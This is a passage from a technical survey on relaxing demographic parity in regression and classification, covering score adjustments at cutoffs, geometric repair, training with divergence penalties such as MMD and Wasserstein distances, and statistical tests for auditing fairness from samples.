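A tolerance relaxes parity at every rank. The alternative is to require exact parity for some scores and nothing for the rest. Charpentier and colleagues do this at chosen cutoffs *z*₁, *z*₂, …, either by prescribing the fraction of each group that must score at or below each cutoff or by requiring only that the fractions match. As with randomised policies, the dual problem puts a price λ on each constraint. A person in group *g* with original score *h* gets the score *y* that minimises

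$$s_g\,(y-h)^2 + \sum_{m:\,y\le z_m}\lambda_{g,m} .$$

The penalty changes only at a cutoff, so people far from every cutoff keep their original score, and some people near a cutoff move just across it. In the example with thirds, a lender who approves scores of 0.52 or more can equalise approval rates by raising the middle third of group 1 from 0.50 to 0.52. No other score changes, and the added error is less than 0.0001. But the lowest third of group 1 is still 0.30 behind.

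Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen cutoffs can hide disparities elsewhere. They recommend reporting the chosen cutoffs and checking how the results change with different ones. They also warn that moving people across a cutoff can disturb the ranking near it. This matters if another organisation later uses the scores with a different cutoff.

Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require parity only above a threshold α. Their examples are a hospital choosing patients for intensive monitoring and an agency allocating subsidised housing, where only high scores lead to action. If a fraction *p* of each group must score at or below α, the best adjusted score at rank *u* is

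$$\tilde Q_g(u) = \begin{cases}\min\{\alpha,\,Q_g(u)\} & u \le p,\\ \max\{\alpha,\,M(u)\} & u > p.\end{cases}$$

Above rank *p*, everyone gets the average of the groups' scores at their own rank, as under full parity. Below it, people keep their own score unless it exceeds α. If the average at rank *p* is below α, the scores above that rank must start slightly above α to keep the fraction at *p*. In the example, with α = 0.7 and *p* = 2/3, the top third of both groups gets 0.825 and all other scores stay the same.

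The designer can fix *p*, for instance because the hospital has a set number of beds, or choose the value that adds the least error. Le Nhat and colleagues prove that the expected disparity above the threshold shrinks with the square root of the calibration sample size, however poor the original model is. In tests on data about law students, US communities and Californian house prices, lowering the threshold gradually moved the results from those of the original model to those of full parity, increasing the error and reducing the Kolmogorov distance.

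Penalising total variation also produces parity for some people and none for others, but the method determines who gets it. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best predictor pairs people from different groups and either gives both the same score or leaves both scores unchanged. Moving two scores closer without making them equal doesn't reduce total variation, so the method merges the pairs that are already close. In the example, limiting total variation to 1/3 has the same effect as parity above 0.7. It merges the top thirds, whose scores differ by 0.05, and leaves the scores of the lowest third of group 1 unchanged.

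Generali Lince and colleagues link the *W*₂ penalty to egalitarianism, because everyone shares the adjustment, and the total variation penalty to sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is that people have enough. The second comparison seems strained, because a sufficientarian would start with the people who have least, while the total variation penalty first adjusts those whose scores are easiest to merge. The practical case for total variation is also weak. In their experiments on law students and US communities, models with a *W*₂ penalty achieved a better trade-off even with unfairness measured by total variation.

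### Geometric repair

A simpler way to relax exact parity is to move everyone part of the way towards it. Geometric repair gives each person the score

$$h_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,h + \lambda\,h^* ,$$

where *h* is the original score, *h*\* is the score under exact parity and λ runs from 0 to 1. It multiplies every gap by 1 − λ, so with squared loss and two groups it is the same as the best adjustment under a *W*₂ limit.

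Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, use it for other criteria too. They define distributional parity as the gap between the groups in approval rate, true-positive rate or false-positive rate, averaged over all thresholds. For approval rates, this average is again the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups' score distributions. For true-positive rates, it is the same distance, but computed only on people who would repay.

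They prove that the disparity is convex in λ for each of these rates. People keep their order within each group as λ changes, so the score at each rank changes linearly. The gap between groups at each rank is therefore linear in λ, which makes its absolute value convex, and the average of these absolute values over ranks is convex too. For approval rates, the disparity falls linearly to zero at λ = 1. For true-positive rates, it can reach its minimum earlier and rise again, but because it is convex, a simple search over λ finds the best value. The search covers only the repaired models, so another model may do better.

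Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also state that for approval rates the repaired models are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model has less disparity without changing scores more. They measure change by the average absolute difference from the original scores. The claim is true when the groups are the same size, but not in general. If group 1 in the example were a tenth of the population, full repair would change scores by 0.027 on average. Giving group 1 the same score distribution as group 0 would also achieve exact parity but change scores by only 0.015.

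With squared loss, the claim can fail even for equal groups. In the example, reducing the average gap to 0.05 adds 0.0038 to the mean squared error with geometric repair and 0.0029 with soft-thresholding. Geometric repair has the advantage of reducing everyone's gap by the same proportion, which is a different kind of fairness.

### Using group membership to score people

All the rank-based methods require each person's group to assign a score. In the example, the *W*₁ rule changes an original score of 0.50 to 0.425 for someone in group 0 and to 0.55 for someone in group 1. Treating people differently because of their group is called disparate treatment, and the law may prohibit it. An organisation may also lack data on people's groups, or may not be allowed to collect it.

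Removing group from the model's inputs does not produce parity, because other features are correlated with group. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (2020) points out that if the other features determine a person's group exactly, banning the use of group changes nothing, since a rule can reconstruct group from those features.

Something similar happens when the features only partly reveal group. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) shows that, for two groups, the best predictor that satisfies exact parity without seeing group depends on the features only through the best unconstrained prediction and a measure of how strongly the features indicate group, the same measure that appears in the best randomised policy when group is unavailable. Divol and Gaucher describe this as indirect disparate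 treatment. A person's score can also depend on features that are irrelevant to the outcome, because those features are informative about group.

Another disadvantage of the best group-blind predictor is that, unlike a rank-based method, it can reverse the order of two people in the same group, as the lender's best group-blind policy did.

Cutoffs also become harder to use when the predictor cannot use group. When it can, applying a cutoff to the best fair score gives the best fair yes-or-no decision for that cutoff. Divol and Gaucher show that without group, this holds at every cutoff only if the best fair rule never accepts anyone at a higher cutoff whom it rejects at a lower one, and they construct cases where this condition fails.

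Guessing each person's group and then applying the rank-based adjustment can leave part of the gap between groups. Suppose the groups' average scores differ by 0.20, and the right adjustment lowers group 0 by 0.10 and raises group 1 by 0.10. If the guess is correct for 80% of each group, each group's average moves by only 0.06, leaving a gap of 0.08. Generali Lince and colleagues found that this approach left much of the gap in simulated data and gave a worse trade-off than their method on real data.

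Their method uses the probability of belonging to each group instead of a guessed group, and it allows a tolerance as well as exact parity. On the law school and communities data, its trade-off between accuracy and *W*₂ was close to that of the version that takes group membership as an input. It covers only two groups, whereas *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) allows more than two, using randomised predictions. Both need a sample with known group membership to set up the adjustment.

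The adjustment can therefore use group membership openly or infer it from other features. Using it openly preserves the order within each group and lets an auditor see exactly how much each person's score changed. Inferring it avoids an explicit group input, but is usually less accurate and harder to explain to the people affected. When the groups are racial, inferring membership may not remove the legal risk, because both approaches have the purpose that the Office of Legal Counsel objects to.

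## Training a model with a divergence penalty

Adjusting scores by rank usually requires each applicant's group at the moment of scoring. A penalty during training requires it only in the training data. The designer adds a multiple of the divergence to the prediction loss and trains the model to make the sum small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[\text{loss of } h_\theta] + \lambda\, D(P_{1,\theta},\,P_{0,\theta}) .$$

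Here θ stands for the weights of the model *h*, and *P*₀,θ and *P*₁,θ are the score distributions it gives the two groups. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent. At each step the computer draws a small batch of people, estimates how the sum changes with each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the sum. In a typical set-up, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) penalises the MMD between the groups in a neural network's internal representation, with λ fixed at 10, a fixed Gaussian kernel and batches of 64 people.

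### What a fixed weight gives up

This sum does not include the tolerance ε. To meet it, the designer trains a model with some λ and measures the divergence on held-out data. If the divergence is above ε, the designer raises λ and trains again. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a similar search that took seven full training runs to meet a different requirement, that at least half of a network's parameters be zero.

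In a convex problem, some value of λ gives the same solution as the limit, because the dual problem finds exactly such a price. Training isn't convex in the model's weights, so there may be no such value. Suppose training can produce only three models:

| Model | Error rate | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 0.20 |
| B | 23% | 0.05 |
| C | 24% | 0 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, the best permitted model is B. But the penalised sum is lowest for A when λ is below 0.45 and lowest for C when λ is above it, so no λ selects B. Ramirez and colleagues prove that this can also happen with a smooth function of one variable. A designer willing to randomise doesn't need B. Using A for a random quarter of applicants and C for the rest keeps a convex divergence within 0.05 and gives an error rate of only 21.75%.

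The designer can also adjust λ during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(D - \varepsilon)\} .$$

The penalty weight λ rises while the divergence exceeds the tolerance and falls when the divergence is below it, at a speed set by η. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed values of λ, spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the 70% target. Among the values that kept the average above 70%, the one that came closest to it had an accuracy of 74%. When they used the same 20 values for η instead, 15 hit the target, with an accuracy of 84%. They acknowledge that a finer grid might have found a fixed λ that worked. Adjusting λ made each run about 5% longer. They still accept fixed penalties for preferences that have no definite threshold.

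Neither method is certain to meet the limit. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) found no algorithm with a convergence guarantee for the general problem, where the loss and the constraint are both non-convex, non-smooth and estimated from random batches.

### Measures with a usable gradient

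Gradient descent works only if small changes in the scores change the penalty. In a batch of continuous scores, no two people have exactly the same score, so the total variation between the groups is 1. It stays at 1 after any small change, so its gradient is zero. The Kolmogorov distance has the same problem because it changes only when two people swap places in the ranking. A designer who wants to limit either distance usually has to train with another measure and check the distance afterward.

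The Wasserstein-1 distance has a usable gradient. If a batch contains equally many people from each group, one can compute the distance by sorting each group's scores and averaging the absolute gaps between scores of equal rank. Gradient descent then moves each score towards the score of the same rank in the other group. *findr* (2026) trains a model for credit decisions with this penalty and notes that sorting gives its exact value on the sample. For the squared *W*₂ distance, *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (2026) proves that gradients computed by sorting approach those for the whole population as the sample grows.

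MMD is smooth, but the width of its kernel can make the penalty useless. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.2, everyone in the other scores 0.8, and the Gaussian kernel has a width of 0.05. The penalty is close to its maximum, but the kernel is so flat at this distance that the gradient is practically zero, and training doesn't bring the groups together. With a very wide kernel, the Gaussian curve is almost a parabola over the range of the scores, and

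$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{(\text{difference in average scores})^2}{\sigma^2} .$$

If the Gaussian kernel in a maximum mean discrepancy penalty is too wide, the penalty barely responds to differences between groups that leave their average scores equal. Suppose half of one group scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9, while everyone in the other group scores 0.5. The penalty is almost zero, although a cutoff of 0.6 approves half of the first group and nobody in the second. A common remedy is the median heuristic, which sets the kernel width to the median distance between data points.

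### Why small batches overstate disparity

Suppose two groups both have an approval rate of 50%, and a batch contains four people from each. The rates in the batch will usually differ by chance, and the gap averages 27 percentage points. With 32 people from each group, the gap still averages 10 points.

Rychener and colleagues prove that a penalty based on any IPM has this upward bias. The penalty is convex in the score distributions, which makes the best randomised policy easy to find but the penalty hard to estimate. The score distributions in a sample equal the true ones on average, and the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average.

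The plug-in estimate of squared MMD is biased upward because it averages the kernel over all pairs in the batch, including each person paired with themselves. These self-pairs always have a similarity of 1, which inflates the average similarity within groups. With σ = 0.3, the squared MMD between the three-score lender's groups is 0.069, but the plug-in estimate averages 0.247 with four people from each group and 0.091 with 32 from each.

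This wouldn't matter if the bias were the same for every model. But with *n* people from each group it equals

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\big(1-\mathbb{E}\,k(Z,Z')\big)+\big(1-\mathbb{E}\,k(W,W')\big)\Big],$$

where *Z* and *Z*′ are the scores of two random members of one group, and *W* and *W*′ of the other. The bias grows as the scores within each group spread out. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by giving everyone in a group similar scores, which makes the predictions worse and does nothing for parity.

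The solution is to leave out the self-pairs. With *n*₀ and *n*₁ people from the two groups in the batch, the estimate becomes

$$\hat U = \sum_{g}\frac{1}{n_g(n_g-1)}\sum_{i\ne j \text{ in } g} k(z_i,z_j)\;-\;\frac{2}{n_0 n_1}\sum_{i \text{ in } 0,\ j \text{ in } 1} k(z_i,z_j) .$$

This is a U-statistic, an average over distinct pairs. It can be negative in a single batch, but its average over batches is exactly the squared MMD. Replacing the kernel by −|*z* − *z*′| gives twice the squared 𝓛²-distance. The estimates are unbiased only for the squared distances, because taking a square root introduces a bias.

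The formula needs at least two people from each group, and a random batch of fixed size may not contain them. Rychener and colleagues therefore keep drawing people until the batch has reached its target size and includes two from each group. This introduces a new bias in the prediction loss, because any drawing past the target size stops when the scarcer group gets its second member, which over-represents that group. For example, if the target size is four and a group makes up 10% of the population, a plain average would give that group 16% of the weight in the loss.

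They correct this by halving the weights of the scarcer group's two members in any batch that exceeds its target size, then rescaling so that the weights sum to 1. In a batch of seven, for example, those two people get a weight of 1/12 each and the other five get 1/6 each. Both parts of the gradient are then unbiased, and with suitable step sizes training converges, in expectation, to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best model. With a fixed dataset, it is easier to draw a set number of people from each group separately, and the loss then needs no correction.

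An unbiased estimate also matters when the penalty weight λ changes during training. If the gap in a batch averages 0.27 even at exact parity, a rule that compares it with a tolerance of 0.05 will, on average, keep raising λ. For MMD, the designer can avoid this by comparing the U-statistic with ε².

### Early experiments with unbiased gradients

In 2022, Rychener and colleagues compared biased and unbiased gradients for the squared 𝓛²-distance. They first trained a small network on simulated data in which the relationship between features and outcome changed after every 2,000 people. With biased gradients and batches of four, the model stopped improving after about 500 people, at a relatively high loss. With batches of 50, it learned slowly but eventually did better. With unbiased gradients and batches of four, it learned quickly and reached a low loss.

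They then compared their method with others on real data, measuring unfairness by the Kolmogorov distance. They scored each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against unfairness, so higher values mean a better trade-off. Oneto and colleagues had proposed a penalty based on the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed variant of the Wasserstein distance.

| Dataset | Unbiased 𝓛² penalty: area | Time | Sinkhorn penalty: area | Time |
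|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.823 | 7 s | 0.825 | 416 s |
| Communities and Crime | 0.829 | 8 s | 0.829 | 217 s |
| COMPAS | 0.661 | 10 s | 0.666 | 2,299 s |

The trade-offs are practically the same, so the advantage is speed. On Adult, a larger dataset from the 1994 US census, the Sinkhorn method ran out of memory. Cho and colleagues' biased-gradient method took about as long there as the unbiased method, but its area was 0.769 compared with 0.842. For linear models on COMPAS, an older method that relaxes the fairness constraint to a convex one did better than the 𝓛² penalty, with an area of 0.625 compared with 0.605, and took under half a second.

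### Estimating an f-divergence

F-divergences are harder to estimate from batches because they depend on ratios of probabilities. Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2023), in *f-FERM*, remove the ratio with the convex conjugate of *f*, defined as *f*\*(*a*) = sup*ᵣ* {*a r* − *f*(*r*)}. A convex function is the largest of the straight lines that lie below it, so *f*(*r*) = sup*ₐ* {*a r* − *f*\*(*a*)}. Their penalty compares the joint distribution of prediction and group with the one that would hold if the two were independent. It can be written as

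$$\max_{A}\ \sum_{j,k}\Big[A_{jk}\Pr(\hat y=j,\ \text{group } k) - f^*(A_{jk})\Pr(\hat y=j)\Pr(\text{group } k)\Big] ,$$

with one number *A*ⱼₖ for each combination of predicted class *j* and group *k*. For KL divergence, *f*\*(*a*) is *e*^(*a*−1), the best *A*ⱼₖ is 1 plus the log ratio of the two probabilities, and the penalty equals the mutual information between prediction and group.

For fixed *A*, the expression is an average over people, so a random batch of any size gives an unbiased gradient. The algorithm alternates between changing the model slightly to lower the penalised loss and changing *A* slightly to raise the estimate of the divergence. Baharlouei and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a point with a gradient below any chosen size δ, even with batches of one person. The number of steps in their bound grows as 1/δ⁸, so halving δ multiplies the bound by 256. Some variants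 have better bounds. For chi-squared divergence, where *f*(*t*) = (*t* − 1)², the bound grows as 1/δ⁴ if the batches are large. The proof requires that the model never stops predicting any class.

The method estimates the probability of each class by averaging the model's predicted probabilities, so with two classes the penalty depends only on the groups' average scores. A penalty of zero therefore doesn't ensure equal approval rates. The choice of *f* affects how strongly the method penalises a gap in the averages, but not which gaps it detects.

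On the Adult dataset, with four groups defined by gender and race, the method kept its trade-off between accuracy and parity at batch sizes of 64, 8 and 2, while rival methods got much worse as the batches shrank. When the groups were defined by gender alone, the choice of divergence made little difference. It mattered more with four groups and batches of eight, but no divergence was best in every experiment. Baharlouei and colleagues recommend choosing the divergence by cross-validation.

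*Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization* (Zhong and Tandon, 2023) replaces the table *A* with a small neural network that takes the classifier's output. Since this output can be a continuous probability, the network can in principle detect differences between distributions with equal averages. Training again alternates, with up to 100 updates of the estimating network per classifier update, in batches of 2,048 people for most datasets. The maximum over functions that the network can represent is at most the true divergence, so a network that is too simple or poorly trained makes the classifier look fairer than it is.

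They tested KL, chi-squared and squared Hellinger divergences on five datasets. For demographic parity, chi-squared gave the best trade-off on all four real datasets. Over the whole range of unfairness, the gain over older penalties was at most about 0.01 in the area under the curve. When they compared only models at least as fair as an unpenalised one, they reported a larger gain on Adult, from 0.78 to 0.88. The 0.88 is puzzling, because if the area is an average accuracy over the range, as seems likely from their other figures, it shouldn't exceed the unpenalised model's accuracy of 0.84.

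KL divergence between two groups also becomes unstable when a score appears in only one group's part of a batch. Suppose 2% of both groups get a certain score, and a batch contains 50 people from each. In about 23% of batches, someone in group 1 has the score and nobody in group 0 does, so the plug-in estimate of KL(*P*₁‖*P*₀) is infinite even though the groups may be identical. If a network estimates the divergence instead, it can keep raising its output at that score without limit, so the penalty depends on how long the network trains. Mutual information avoids this because it compares each group with the whole population and, for two groups, never exceeds ln 2. It still needs enough people from each group in the batch, as *MIFair* (2026) warns about its own mutual-information penalty.

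### Which penalty does best

In December 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compared several penalties and proposed a new one. The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence measures the angle between two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{CS}} = -\ln\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\,k(Z,W)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,k(Z,Z')\ \mathbb{E}\,k(W,W')} .$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence uses the same three averages as squared MMD but takes a ratio instead of a difference. For the three-score lender, it is 0.110 with σ = 0.3. Liu and colleagues include pairs of each score with itself when they estimate it, so small batches inflate the estimate, as they do for the plug-in MMD.

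They argue for the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty partly because, for normal distributions, it never exceeds KL divergence, a property they describe as a tighter bound. But this makes it a weaker guarantee of fairness. Any limit on KL also limits the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, while the reverse doesn't hold, so KL is the stricter measure at the same tolerance. The case for the new penalty therefore has to come from the experiments.

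The comparisons covered five datasets, with ten random splits of each. The table gives average accuracy and the parity gap on test data, both in percent, for three of the comparisons. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly score and group depend on each other.

| Penalty | Adult, gender: accuracy | Gap | COMPAS, race: accuracy | Gap | ACSIncome, gender: accuracy | Gap |
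|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 16.5 | 67.0 | 17.2 | 82.0 | 10.3 |
| Difference in averages | 82.4 | 1.3 | 65.0 | 8.7 | 81.3 | 1.0 |
| MMD | 81.9 | 2.5 | 64.4 | 4.4 | 80.9 | 2.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9 | 2.7 | 64.5 | 2.2 | 81.4 | 1.5 |
| Mutual information | 81.8 | 0.7 | 67.2 | 5.6 | 80.0 | 0.4 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3 | 2.4 | 65.6 | 1.8 | 81.9 | 0.8 |

In all three comparisons, Cauchy–Schwarz has higher accuracy and a smaller gap than MMD and HSIC. Mutual information has the smallest gap but the lowest accuracy on Adult and ACSIncome. On COMPAS, it has the highest accuracy and a fairly large gap. When Liu and colleagues varied the penalty weight and compared models of equal accuracy, Cauchy–Schwarz usually had the smallest gap. But on ACSIncome with race as the sensitive attribute, penalising the difference in averages gave both higher accuracy and a smaller gap than Cauchy–Schwarz.

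The table says little about MMD as a measure of score distributions, because the MMD penalty in this study compares the network's internal representations. The penalty closest to an MMD on scores is HSIC. With two groups and a kernel that is 1 for people in the same group and 0 otherwise, it equals

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = 2\,(s_0 s_1)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2 ,$$

where *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the group shares. Like a fixed limit on mutual information, a fixed weight on HSIC therefore protects small groups less. If one group makes up a tenth of the population, the penalty for a given MMD is about an eighth of what it would be with equal groups.

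On Adult, four of the five penalties worsened another disparity, the difference between women's and men's true-positive rates. The difference was 8.4 percentage points without a penalty. It rose to between 12 and 20 points with the penalties on averages, MMD, HSIC and mutual information, and fell to 2.3 points with Cauchy–Schwarz. The result for normal distributions doesn't explain this pattern, which is worth trying to reproduce.

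Results from 2026 suggest that tuning matters about as much as the choice of measure. *OT-FairBoost* (2026), which adds a Wasserstein penalty to gradient-boosted decision trees, tried 100 random configurations for each model it compared, because models trained for fairness are especially sensitive to their settings. *FairSplit* (2026) tested an HSIC penalty on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. With a Gaussian kernel, every width between 2 and 10 reduced the parity gap by 53% to 65%. A Laplacian kernel, which has a sharper peak, reduced it by only 33% with the same penalty weight. But a penalty with the same weight can be stronger under one kernel than another, so this doesn't show that the Laplacian kernel is worse at equal accuracy. Training with the HSIC penalty took 17% to 22% longer than training without a penalty.

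*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) argues that a dependence penalty may not measure the parity a designer wants. If only the groups' averages matter, pushing for full independence can reduce accuracy even when the averages are already equal. The objection is fair when, for example, a regulator checks only average pay, but not for a lender whose cutoff may change.

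### Parity that is lost on new data

A model can satisfy the limit on its training data and violate it on new people. Kliachkin and colleagues trained networks to predict whether each of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000, with white and non-white people as the two groups. One network had a penalty on the difference in accuracy between the groups. Its Wasserstein distance between the groups was 0.004 on the training data and 0.059 on the test data. Without a penalty, the distance rose from 0.062 to 0.183. The penalised network was still fairer on new data by this measure, but relying on its training figure would underestimate the distance by a factor of about 15.

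In a second experiment, with five groups defined by marital status, a penalised network met every limit in training but violated the limit for divorced people on test data. Ramirez and colleagues concede that an adjustable weight doesn't solve this problem, because the weight responds only to the training data. Using separate validation data to decide when to stop adjusting the weight helps, provided the new applicants come from the same population.

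If the population may change, the designer can require fairness for every distribution close to the training data. Baharlouei and colleagues propose two methods that let the joint probabilities of prediction and group shift. For small shifts, f-DRO penalises how sensitive the divergence is to each probability. Their published formula omits the divergence itself, which a standard first-order approximation would include. For larger shifts, f-infinity raises every joint probability by δ, lowers every probability under independence by δ, and penalises the divergence between the results. This needs no inner maximisation, but it is very conservative, because the altered probabilities no longer sum to 1 and the penalty is positive even at exact parity. With KL divergence, δ must also be smaller than the smallest probability under independence. For example, if the smallest group makes up 2% of the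 population and the model approves 20% of people, δ must be below 0.004.

They tested both methods by training models on census data from California or Texas, with a parity violation of 0.02, and applying them in all 50 states. F-infinity kept the violation lower, but f-DRO was more accurate. In another test, they randomly changed the recorded gender of up to 20% of people in the Adult data. Among models with 80% accuracy, both methods had smaller parity violations than the other methods tested, and f-DRO had the smallest.

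Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, let people's features change instead. They require

$$\sup_{Q:\ W(Q,\hat P)\le\delta}\ \text{disparity}(Q) \le \varepsilon ,$$

where *P̂* is the distribution of the training data and *W* is a Wasserstein distance between populations. They prefer it to an f-divergence because many f-divergences treat a population with any new feature values as infinitely far away, and new applicants nearly always have some. Like Taskesen and colleagues, they hold everyone's group and outcome fixed.

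In the simplest version, each person's features can move by at most δ. Suppose a model approves 40% of group 0 and 38% of group 1. If a move of δ could lift 3% of group 0 above the cutoff and drop 3% of group 1 below it, the worst-case gap is 8 percentage points instead of 2. A robust constraint therefore favours models that put few people near the cutoff, even if a slightly different model would have a smaller gap on the training data. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that as δ shrinks to zero, the best robust model approaches the best model under the ordinary constraint, provided some model satisfies that constraint with strict inequality.

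## Auditing a policy from a sample

A model can look much fairer on its training data than on new people, so an auditor needs scores from people whose data was not used in training. Even then, the sample gives only an estimate, because two groups with the same score distribution will usually look different in a finite sample. The size of this apparent difference depends on the divergence used and the number of people sampled.

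### How far apart identical groups look

Suppose two groups have the same continuous distribution of scores, and an auditor draws 500 people from each. No two people share a score, so the total variation between the samples is 1, and it is still 1 with 50,000 people from each group. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) proves that this estimate need not approach the true total variation however much data there is, while the same kind of estimate does approach the true value for the Kolmogorov distance, the Wasserstein distance and MMD.

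No estimator can reliably recover total variation from a sample without assumptions about the distributions. If the sixth decimal of the score is always even in group 0 and always odd in group 1, total variation is 1, but on almost any comparison the samples look as if they came from the same distribution. There are infinitely many patterns of this kind, and no finite sample can rule them all out.

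The usual remedy is to sort the scores into bins. With *K* equally likely bins and *n* people from each group, the total variation between identical groups averages about

$$\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{\pi n}} .$$

Even if two groups have the same score distribution, the total variation distance between their sample histograms will usually be above zero. With 500 people per group and 20 equally likely bins, it averages about 0.11, so a measured value of 0.11 is no evidence of disparity. Using five bins would lower the average to about 0.05, but wider bins can hide more of any real difference.

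Binned KL divergence is infinite if a bin is empty in the reference group's sample but not in the other group's. If a bin holds 0.5% of each group, this happens in about 7% of audits that sample 500 people per group. When the estimate is finite, it averages about (*K* − 1)/*n* for groups with identical score distributions, where *K* is the number of bins and *n* is the number of people sampled from each group. With 20 bins and 500 people per group, that is about 0.04, twice the limit of 0.02 that guarantees a gap below 0.10 between the groups in every decision.

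The next table gives typical values for identical groups whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Measure | 500 per group | 50,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, raw scores | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation, 20 bins | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| KL, 20 bins | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Kolmogorov | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| MMD, σ = 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

The last three measures need no bins, and their error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The error for KL appears to shrink faster only because KL behaves like a squared distance. According to the review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), the error of the Wasserstein estimate shrinks more slowly the more scores an auditor compares at once, while the rate for MMD stays the same.

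For the Kolmogorov distance, a simple formula gives the margin of error. With 95% confidence, a group's true cumulative distribution function lies everywhere within

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of the one in the sample, which is ±0.043 for 1,000 people. For the bands around both groups to hold at once, each must widen to ±0.047, so the Kolmogorov distance could be up to 0.094 larger than the sample suggests. To show that it is at most 0.10, the auditor would have to observe a gap of no more than 0.006. Identical groups of 1,000 show a gap of about 0.04 on average, so even a perfectly fair lender would almost always fail. With 5,000 people from each group the observed gap could be as large as 0.058, and identical groups would nearly always pass. The same margins apply to the Wasserstein-1 distance for scores between 0 and 1, although they are wider than necessary there.

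### Equality, violation and compliance

An auditor can test the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal, that their divergence is at most ε, or that it is at least ε. A statistical test limits the chance of wrongly rejecting its hypothesis, so only a rejection counts as evidence. Rejecting equality shows only that the distributions differ. Rejecting "at most ε" shows that the policy violates the limit, and rejecting "at least ε" shows that it complies.

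For example, suppose a lender may have a gap of up to 0.05 in approval rates, and half of group 0 is approved in the sample. At the 5% level, the tests come out as follows:

| People per group | Observed gap | Difference shown? | Violation shown? | Compliance shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.03 | No | No | No |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first row, the sample is too small to support a conclusion. In the second, the groups certainly differ, but by less than the limit. An auditor who tested only for equality would clear the lender in the first row and accuse it in the second.

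Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, object that an equality test may fail to reject only because it has too little data, and that with enough data it rejects almost any pair of real distributions. They recommend equivalence tests, which start from the hypothesis that the difference is at least ε. Drug researchers use these to show that a cheaper medicine works about as well as an existing one. Whether a regulator should test for violations or for compliance depends on who should bear the burden of proof. A regulator who wants to fine a lender should have to show a violation, but one who licenses scoring models could reasonably ask the developer to show compliance. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) shows how to turn a good test for violations into a test for compliance by recalculating its critical value.

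Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that comparing a single estimate with a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Suppose an employer selects half of all applicants, whatever their group. In a group of 20, it will by chance select fewer than 8, and so fail the four-fifths rule, about 13% of the time. An audit of 50 such groups, defined by combinations of race, sex and age, would flag six or seven on average.

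*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) therefore uses different methods for large and small groups. For large groups, it divides the gap by its standard error, as in the table above. For small groups, it uses Bayesian statistics to calculate a range of plausible selection rates. If an employer selects 6 people from a group of 20, and all rates were considered equally plausible beforehand, the 95% range is about 15% to 52%. This range is more informative than a passing result because it shows that the data are compatible with both equal treatment and a 35-point gap.

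An auditor who pays for each query to a model may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after every query would raise the false alarm rate far above 5%, because each repetition is another chance to be wrong. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops tolerance-based tests for this setting that let the auditor examine people one at a time. If the model returns only decisions, the auditor can check approval rates at the current cutoff, but not whether parity would hold at another cutoff.

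### Testing with MMD

The standard test of equality with MMD is a permutation test:

1. Calculate the MMD between the two groups in the sample.
2. Pool everyone's scores and reassign the group labels at random, keeping the group sizes the same.
3. Calculate the MMD between the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and reject equality if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an MMD at least as large as the original.

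If the groups have the same distribution, the original labels are one more random assignment, so the test is valid for any sample size. Suppose an auditor sees 100 people from each of the three-score lender's groups, in exactly the proportions given earlier. With σ = 0.3, the MMD is 0.263. Only about one shuffle in 20 gives an MMD above 0.16, so the auditor can reject equality.

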